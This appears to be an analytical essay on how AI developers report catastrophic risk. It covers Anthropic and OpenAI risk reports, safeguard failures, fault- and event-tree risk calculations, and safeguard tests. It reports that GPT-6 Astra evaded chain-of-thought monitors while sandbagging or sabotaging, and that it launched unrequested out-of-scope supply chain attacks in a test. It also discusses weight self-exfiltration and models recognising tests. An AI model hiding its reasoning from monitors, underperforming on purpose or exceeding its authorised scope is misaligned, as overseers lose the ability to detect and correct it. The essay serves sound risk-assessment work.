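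System cards can also apply one model's rating to another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic relied on Fable 5's very low rating, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. But the August report gave a new rating that described the situation on 15 July, so Anthropic was still publishing the old rating, and using it to assess a new model, nine days after that date. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the lag between 15 July and the report's publication long at the current pace of development.

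The higher rating doesn't mean that the models suddenly became more dangerous, and Anthropic concedes in the August report that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". ai.rud.is (2026), a personal site that examined the report for its cyber content, traces much of the change to hacking. It identifies the immediate cause as an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and with internet access. Yet Anthropic's report has no cyber chapter and doesn't rate cyber risk, because Anthropic's policy doesn't cover offensive hacking. Readers can learn that cyber evidence raised the misalignment rating, but not how much risk Anthropic thinks its models pose when hackers use them.

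The February and August ratings also differ in scope. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls the relevant threat "sabotage", while the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons between the two reports.

Part of Anthropic's argument for the "low" rating in August concerns the models themselves. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer without anyone noticing. It also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". These claims would still offer some reassurance if the monitoring failed.

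The rest of the argument depends more on mitigations. Anthropic thinks they would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model were secretly misaligned throughout. With this second judgment, which is part of its estimate of risk when mitigations fail, Anthropic concedes a sizeable chance that they would not be enough in the worst case. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that this case is very unlikely.

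Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It describes the worst case as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone. Together, the four can support "very unlikely" as long as they don't share a weakness, but they may well share one. Anthropic acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, both the current models and the earlier ones it uses for comparison could have looked safer than they were.

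Anthropic also treats reversible harm separately from irreversible harm. The distinction matters because some of its internal monitoring reviews a model's actions only afterwards. Such monitoring might catch bad code before it caused much trouble, but discovering a day later that a model had copied its own weights elsewhere would not undo the copying. Only measures that block the action in time, such as sandboxing, could prevent that harm.

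The August report also covers Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 had no public release to prompt a system card, and an assessment that waited for a release would miss a model like this. thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

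### OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes unmitigated cyber capability more plainly than Anthropic's Risk Report does. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, then lists the protections it added, including stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

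OpenAI had said before the release that it wanted to be open about "what risks remain". The overview only partly does this, because most of its evidence compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol and also better at hacking, so successful jailbreaks may be rarer but more harmful. A reader can't tell from the overview whether the residual risk rose or fell.

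OpenAI also limits who can use the most dangerous skills. Before the release, it announced plans to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers, then to extend it for defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the overview does not compare what the two groups of users can do, so it does not show how much an attacker would gain from access to the less restricted version.

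The most useful disclosure about a weakening mitigation concerns Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of bad intentions, but it found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately without being caught, the monitors missed it. Astra also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

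OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which someone instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, which makes Astra's ability to evade monitors less worrying. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

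But the two findings are partly connected. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flagging relies partly on reading the chain of thought, some of that drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. A check based only on the model's actions, such as which files it opened, would help show how much of the drop came from better behaviour. OpenAI wants ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

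The way customers use Astra has also changed since its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. People have less opportunity to watch each step when an agent runs continuously. That would make monitoring more important, but OpenAI reports that one form of monitoring has become less dependable.

### Which failures the companies name

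The table sets out some of the failures that these documents describe, including two past incidents that Anthropic disclosed in August.

| Failure | Likelihood | Consequence | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable state gains access to Mythos 5 without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights | "Significant chance" if it makes a determined attempt | Use of the model's biological capabilities without safeguards | No estimate alongside the risk rating |
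| Someone breaks Fable 5's cyber classifiers | "Extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Access to roughly Mythos 5's hacking ability | No estimate alongside that judgement |
| Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning | Monitors missed deliberate underperformance and some sabotage in adversarial tests | No estimate | No estimate |
| Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms | Has happened | Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse | About eleven months |
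| Contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview | Has happened | Unauthorised access to an unreleased model for two weeks | Several weeks, until an outside report |

The companies give some idea of how likely possible failures are, but not of how long they would take to notice one. Anthropic knows how long its past failures lasted, but they give only a rough idea of how often to expect more. An assessor needs to know both likelihood and duration, since a classifier failure that lasts eleven months gives attackers far more opportunities than one that lasts an hour.

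The eleven-month failure began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of alerts. Because of this common-cause failure, Anthropic did not have the logs that might have revealed that nothing was blocking the exchanges.

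About 50,000 contractors, hired through outside firms to rate the answers of Anthropic's models, generated some 133 million exchanges on the affected platforms. At many of those firms, the hiring checks would not have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker from getting a job. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the exchanges for high-risk biological content. It flagged 1,197, or about one in 110,000. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's staff and 378 from safety testing. Anthropic's reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the testing. They found nothing clearly malicious, though someone might have been able to misuse a handful of the exchanges.

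That is fairly reassuring about the past, although it relies on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the right exchanges. It is weaker evidence of what could have happened, since a malicious contractor would have had months to exploit the gap. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Clubic reports that the risk rating for chemical and biological weapons rose from very low to low but not negligible. Anthropic had already used the latter wording in June for known weapons.

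NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives investors a broader warning that its safeguards against weapons development could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended". Any safeguard could fail in these ways, so a developer has to be more specific to inform its readers.

### What outside reviewers could check

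METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It examines whether the evidence and reasoning in a report support the conclusion, and gives its findings as a written argument rather than a score. This approach suits a document like the August report, where the overall rating depends on a chain of claims and a weak step could undermine it.

Reviewers' access has varied considerably. METR received an unredacted text and other material for its review (METR, 2026) of a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the two versions, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May for the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews lets readers see what changed between versions,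 which a single review of the final text would not show.

Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research in any field was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still be very low for reasons Anthropic did not give, but anyone who relies on the rating has no better evidence for it than the report contains. Such evidence has since become harder to gather. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of a model's ability to automate research had saturated, which means that they could no longer distinguish well between capable models.

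METR had much less information when it reviewed the August misalignment rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only a report can test its logic, but they cannot verify that the monitoring it describes was switched on.

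Another reviewer of the August report, a copy of Mythos 5, had far wider access. Before publication, Anthropic had it check the misalignment section against many of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reports that it finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believes internally, but criticized one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified. The section cited a mechanism for excluding certain data, but that mechanism had failed several times for a collection of alignment research.

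This objection is valuable because it concerns a mitigation that had failed in practice, and METR could hardly have discovered that failure from the report alone. The favourable verdict deserves less weight because Mythos 5 is one of the models whose alignment the section assesses. A human reviewer with the same access could check both the objection and the verdict.

### Silence about a control

A developer's public risk report may leave out good controls that the developer has. Anthropic removes text from its public risk assessments if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. So if a report doesn't mention a backup for a failed classifier, for example, readers can't conclude that there is none. An outside reviewer who grades companies on their public documents measures how much they disclose, and a company that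 scores poorly can fairly object that it does more than it publishes.

This objection only partly holds, because a company can't expect outsiders to count a control as evidence of low risk if it doesn't disclose that control. The company could state that the control exists, what it protects against and who has tested it, while keeping the technical details private. It could also say whether and where it has removed text. METR, for example, stated that Anthropic had made no redactions to its October review. Readers could then tell whether a protection was missing or had been left out of the report.

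Readers can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a safeguard is in place when it is not. When Anthropic published its February Risk Report, its biological classifiers had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months, and it discovered this only afterwards. Until then, Anthropic itself wrongly believed that the classifiers covered all of its traffic. To find the problem, someone would have had to send a dangerous request through those platforms and see whether anything blocked it. More disclosure or a closer reading of the report would not have revealed it.

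## How the risk estimates are calculated

Anthropic and OpenAI name some of the failures that could undermine their safeguards, but readers can't work out from their documents how much those failures add to the overall risk. The calculation is simple in principle. For every combination of working and failed mitigations, an assessor needs to know how likely that combination is and how much risk there is while it lasts. The averaged risk is the sum of the products:

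averaged risk = Σ P(*s*) × R(*s*)

Here *s* is one state of the mitigations, such as "classifier down, monitoring working". P(*s*) is the probability of that state, and R(*s*) is the risk in it. The states must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The residual risk, the unmitigated risk and each failure-case risk are values of R(*s*) for particular states.

Two mitigations that can each be working or not working have four possible states, but ten have 1,024, so engineers draw trees to keep track of the combinations. An event tree starts with a triggering event, such as someone's attempt to make a weapon, and branches at each safeguard based on whether it stops the attempt. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end. The assessor can use an event tree to find R(*s*).

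A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure, such as "nothing is screening requests", back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If two causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. The probability at an OR gate is the sum of their probabilities minus that product, because the sum double-counts the cases where both causes occur. A fault tree helps to find P(*s*).

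*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both trees to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Nuclear and aviation engineers still combine them, and Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose people make 20 serious attempts a year to cause a biological disaster. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success with the model's unrestricted help and a 0.2% chance without it. That makes 0.2 successes a year with the model and 0.04 without it. The difference of 0.16 a year, or about one extra disaster every six years, is the unmitigated risk the model adds.

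This assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If it led to ten more attempts a year, there would be 0.3 successes with the model, and the added risk would be 0.26.

The developer has two mitigations. A classifier stops 95% of attempts to get the model's help. Account monitoring then catches 80% of the remaining attempts early enough to stop the model from helping. People whose attempts are stopped can still go ahead without the model, but their chance of success falls back to 0.2%, so they add nothing to the risk. With both mitigations working, the residual risk is 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.0016 events a year.

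If the classifier is down, the risk rises to 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, because only monitoring reduces it. If monitoring is down, the risk is 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008. If both are down, the risk returns to 0.16.

Suppose the classifier is down 2% of the time and monitoring is down 5% of the time. If the outages are independent, both are down 0.1% of the time (2% of 5%). The table gives the sum for this case and for one in which a single fault can take down both mitigations.

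| State | Added risk (events a year) | Share of time, independent outages | Contribution to averaged risk | Share of time, with a shared fault | Contribution to averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.0016 | 93.1% | 0.00149 | 94% | 0.00150 |
| Only the classifier is down | 0.032 | 1.9% | 0.00061 | 1% | 0.00032 |
| Only monitoring is down | 0.008 | 4.9% | 0.00039 | 4% | 0.00032 |
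| Both are down | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.00016 | 1% | 0.00160 |
| Averaged risk | | | 0.0026 | | 0.0037 |

If outages are independent, the averaged risk is about 0.0026, two-thirds higher than the residual risk. At least one mitigation is down only 7% of the time, but those hours account for 44% of the averaged risk.

These figures are counts of events, so an assessor multiplies them by the average harm per event to get expected harm. That average is harder to estimate when a few events could be far worse than the rest. In that case, a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed some amount, such as a thousand deaths.

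### When one fault disables both mitigations

A common-cause failure could occur in the example if the classifier and the monitoring read their settings from the same file. Suppose bad edits to that file take both down together 1% of the time, while the classifier is still down 2% of the time in total and the monitoring 5%. At least one of them is then down 6% of the time instead of 6.9%, but the averaged risk rises by about 41%, to 0.0037, and the double failure now accounts for about 43% of it.

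An assessor who measured each mitigation's downtime separately would miss this. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers was a failure of this kind. In the example, giving each mitigation its own settings file would lower the averaged risk back to 0.0026 without making either mitigation more reliable.

Chemical plants handle this problem with a rule from layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified form of risk calculation. An assessor may count a safeguard as a separate layer only if it works regardless of what started the accident and whether the other layers have failed. Two alarms on the same power supply count as one layer, as would the classifier and monitoring that share a settings file. An assessor who counted only the classifier would get 0.16 × 0.069, or about 0.011 events a year, where 0.069 is the share of attempts that get past the classifier because it misses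 them or is down. This is about three times the true figure of 0.0037, but it is safe to use because the averaged risk cannot exceed it, however much the outages overlap.

The rule is harder to apply to safety training, where there is no physical connection, such as a power cable, to trace. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far different training techniques could fail for the same reasons. In their example, ten layers each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together with probability one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

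They then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developer's goals. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The first is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two to the same five plus collusion between AI systems. Using all three might therefore protect a developer little more than using one.

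Other pairs complement each other better. Representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to early deception. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, may expose that deception, but it has several weaknesses that representation engineering lacks. Both could fail if a model generalised dangerously from its safety training, a weakness that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques.

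The analysis is theoretical and explicitly exploratory, and its table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. A shared failure mode shows only that two techniques might each fail under the same condition, not that they will fail together, so the comparison can't provide a correlation for the calculation. It does give assessors good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar techniques.

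Correlation between failures can change which technique is worth adding. Suppose a first layer fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers the joint failure rate to 2%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but always when the first does, leaves the joint rate at 10%.

### Which mitigation matters most

An assessor can rank mitigations by how many times higher the averaged risk becomes when one of them is known to have failed. Nuclear engineers call this ratio the risk achievement worth. In the example with independent outages, a classifier failure raises the averaged risk from 0.0026 to 0.038, a factor of about 14.5. A monitoring failure raises it to 0.011, a factor of about 4.2. The classifier matters more because it stops a larger share of attempts.

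The shared fault raises the factor for the classifier to about 26 and the factor for monitoring to about 10. Half of the classifier's downtime now comes from faults that also disable monitoring, so when the classifier is down, monitoring is more likely to be down too. Staff who discover one failure should therefore check the other system before they decide how urgent the problem is.

These factors don't take account of how often a mitigation fails. A mitigation that has never failed might have a very large factor, but making it more reliable would achieve little. To decide where to spend money on reliability, the assessor can calculate how far the averaged risk would fall if a mitigation were never down. If outages are independent, it would fall by 28% for the classifier and 17% for monitoring. Both measures rank the classifier above monitoring here, but the rankings can differ in other cases.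 The factors are more useful for deciding what to guard and how fast to respond to a failure, while the reductions in averaged risk are more useful for deciding what to repair.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The example assumes that the share of attempts made while a mitigation is down equals the share of time it is down. That is reasonable if attackers don't know about outages, but attackers who can detect outages may save serious attempts for them. If half of all attempts came while the classifier was down, the averaged risk would be about 0.020, nearly eight times the original estimate. If all of them did, it would be 0.038, the same as when the classifier is known to have failed. An assessor should therefore weight each state by the share of attempts made in it. If that share is unknown, the ranking factor shows how wrong the estimate could be.

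Layers can also share a weakness while both are running. In the example, monitoring catches 80% of the attempts that get past the classifier, but a test of monitoring on its own might measure the share it catches of all attempts. The attempts that get past the classifier may be the ones that look most like honest research, so they could get past monitoring too. If monitoring caught only 40% of them, the residual risk would be 0.0048, three times as high. Testers therefore have to run the second layer on attempts that have already got past the first.

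A similar mistake can come from confusing units of measurement. The 95% in the example refers to whole attempts, each of which might involve hundreds of messages. If the classifier instead blocked 95% of individual messages, an attacker who needed only one dangerous answer would have a 92% chance of getting it in 50 independent tries. Repeated tries aren't independent in practice, since a classifier that blocks one request may well block the next one like it, but the per-message figure still can't be used as the per-attempt figure.

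Permanent failures need different treatment from outages. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the model's weights and publishes them. After five years, there is almost a 5% chance that a copy is in circulation. This possibility alone adds nearly 0.008 events a year, three times the entire averaged risk from the earlier calculation. An assessor who looked only at the first year would greatly underestimate this contribution.

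Some of the inputs may have no data. A developer can use its logs to measure how often its classifier's server goes down. But there is no data on how many people would seriously attempt a biological attack next year, or on how much a new model would improve their chances, so assessors need risk models and expert judgement to estimate these.

### Models that supply the inputs

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a general method for estimating these probabilities. They explain that an assessor can't simply copy the nuclear industry's methods, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. By contrast, engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its transformers, breakers and lines.

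Their assessors start from a list of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace chains of events forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

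The most detailed estimates so far are for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They multiplied four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

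For example, they modeled ransomware attacks made without AI on small and medium-sized businesses, assuming ten criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, spreading through it and encrypting the files. For each step, experts estimated the chance of success given that the previous step had worked, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

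To add the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware risk model, discussed them, and then revised them. Because this took so much of the experts' time, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts, for the other eight risk models. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the multiplication many thousands of times with values drawn at random from each expert's range.

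The AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In some, this was mostly because AI brought in more attackers, while in others it was because AI made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. An assessor who asked only whether the model makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore have missed part of the risk.

The decreases in estimated damage for two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are less convincing. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI, with less allowance for very large losses, and this alone would lower the average.

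Human and simulated experts disagreed mostly about quantities. For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. There is no record of outcomes to compare the estimates with, so it is unclear which group was right. One human expert also seems to have ignored the starting value, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

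The result is very uncertain. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates put the annual damage from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of outcomes. With an AI that could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Because the two ranges mostly overlap, the model gives some idea of the direction of change but little idea of its absolute size. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

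These are estimates of unmitigated risk, because the researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They reasoned that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of even the leading models. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker obtains such access. In the invented example, this multiplier would be 0.0026 divided by 0.16, or about 0.017. A developer could therefore combine an outside model of unmitigated risk with its own data on safeguards, as long as both define an attempt the same way.

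### Do the numbers give a false sense of precision?

Risk estimates are most useful when there is a limit to compare them with. Campos and colleagues propose that developers set this limit as a probability of a given amount of harm per year. They point to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. With such a limit, an assessor can calculate how effective the mitigations have to be.

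Suppose the limit in the invented example is 0.002 events a year. The residual risk of 0.0016 is below it, but the averaged risk of 0.0026 is above it, even assuming independent outages. The developer could fix this by cutting the classifier's downtime from 2% to about 0.2%, or from 175 hours a year to 19. It could also have the model stop answering whenever the classifier is down, which would reduce the averaged risk to about 0.0019 with no change in the classifier's downtime. This second fix works only if the outage is detected, so it wouldn't help when the classifier is running with the wrong settings. If the residual and averaged risks had only been rated "low", readers couldn't have seen the problem or either fix.

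Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Someone who thinks 0.0026 is far too low has to decide whether the mistake is in the number of attempts, the help the model gives, the classifier's misses or the outages.

An objection to these estimates is that most of the inputs are guesses, and multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks more reliable than it is. Ziosi and colleagues note that scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare risks in different areas or to allocate money. Some harms, such as human rights violations, are hard to quantify, and there is no relevant historical data for loss of control. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts doubted that more detailed models would help while the data are so poor. Extra detail could make the results look more accurate while making them more sensitive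 to weak assumptions.

There is also no good way to check the results, because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Insurers, by contrast, can test a model of flood risk against records of floods. AI models used as simulated experts may also share blind spots with the systems under assessment.

Dependence between inputs makes the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the techniques for modelling these relationships. A copula is a function that links separate probability distributions with a chosen strength of dependence, but whoever chooses the strength may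 have nothing to base it on.

This is a strong reason not to report a single figure, but a much weaker reason not to do the calculation. A verbal rating depends on the same guesses without showing them, and nobody knows how to combine an "unlikely" with a "somewhat unlikely". Some results also hold even if the inputs are wrong. The factors of 14.5 and 4.2 would be the same with 2 attempts a year or 2,000, because the number of attempts cancels out. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that several models might give very different totals for the damage even though the same measure reduces it most in each. Knowing which measure that is may be all a developer needs to set its priorities.

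Where the total does matter, an assessor can give bounds. Suppose nobody knows how far the outages in the example overlap. The averaged risk must lie between about 0.0025, if the outages never coincide, and about 0.0050, if the classifier is down only when monitoring is too. The worst possible overlap doubles the risk, so the overlap would be worth investigating in this example, but it wouldn't change the risk's order of magnitude.

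Uncertainty about the other inputs matters far more. The residual risk depends on the number of attempts, the help the model gives, and the share of attempts that each of the two mitigations misses. If each of these four inputs could be half or twice its stated value, the residual risk could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.026. A Monte Carlo simulation would usually give a narrower range, because all four are unlikely to be at their extremes together. But if the simulation wrongly assumes that the errors are independent, its range will be too narrow. The range of 0.0001 to 0.026 doesn't depend on that assumption.

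Bounds this wide don't settle whether the risk is below a limit of 0.002, but they do show that the developer can't yet claim it is, and that better evidence on any of the four inputs would help. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are helpful in a similar way, because they don't imply that the estimates are accurate to two digits.

Which end of the range to use depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious, upper-end estimates for enforcing a limit, while rougher or lower-end estimates may be enough for choosing between mitigations. But even an upper bound covers only the scenarios in the model. If an assessor has modelled only two of five routes to a disaster, the true risk could be above the top of the range. A report that compares an upper bound with a limit therefore also has to list the routes the calculation covers.

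## What tests of safeguards show

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a risk calculation. Testers can help estimate unmitigated risk by giving people or AI agents a model without safeguards and measuring what they achieve with it. They can help estimate residual risk by attacking the deployed model with every safeguard running, and failure-case risk by repeating the attacks with only one safeguard switched off.

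A developer's argument for release determines which of these tests it needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability safety case relies on the model's limited capabilities, so tests without safeguards can supply most of the evidence. A control safety case is for a model that has dangerous capabilities, so the developer has to show that the mitigations work.

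### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

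The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

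The main result does not rule out uplift from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The raw completion rates are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

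An assessor could use the trial to question the previous section's invented example, in which the model made success five times as likely. Fivefold uplift looks high for a beginner using a mid-2025 model on one laboratory task. But a real attack has many steps, and a 1.4-fold advantage at each of five steps would multiply to more than fivefold. The trial showed no sign of such multiplication, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

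The trial is a poor guide to the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as one. The models tested are about a year older than Mythos 5, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got much more out of the same models. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for someone starting from nothing.

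### AI agents without cyber classifiers

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and counted how often it attacked software outside the task's scope. Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which parts of the environment were in scope.

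Nobody had asked the models for these attacks, so the result has more to do with misalignment than with misuse, and the 29.2% doesn't measure how often Astra would succeed if a criminal ordered the attack. The figure is closer to the case in which the classifiers fail and the model's training still works than to an unmitigated one, because switching off the classifiers leaves the training in place. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but an assessor would need the same test with the classifiers on to know how often they do.

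The rate also can't be applied directly to real use, because Astra may have noticed that its environment was simulated and behaved differently. AISI considers this the main limitation. The results depend heavily on the scenario too. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, quotes an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but both could be accurate because they put the models in different situations. An assessor who had seen only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other situation.

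AISI's newest test measured models' abilities rather than their safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, with safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run with the newest model cost $168.

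This is strong evidence about unmitigated capability against a small network that nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the simulation had no human or AI defenders, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Success is less consistent on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on current commercial software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

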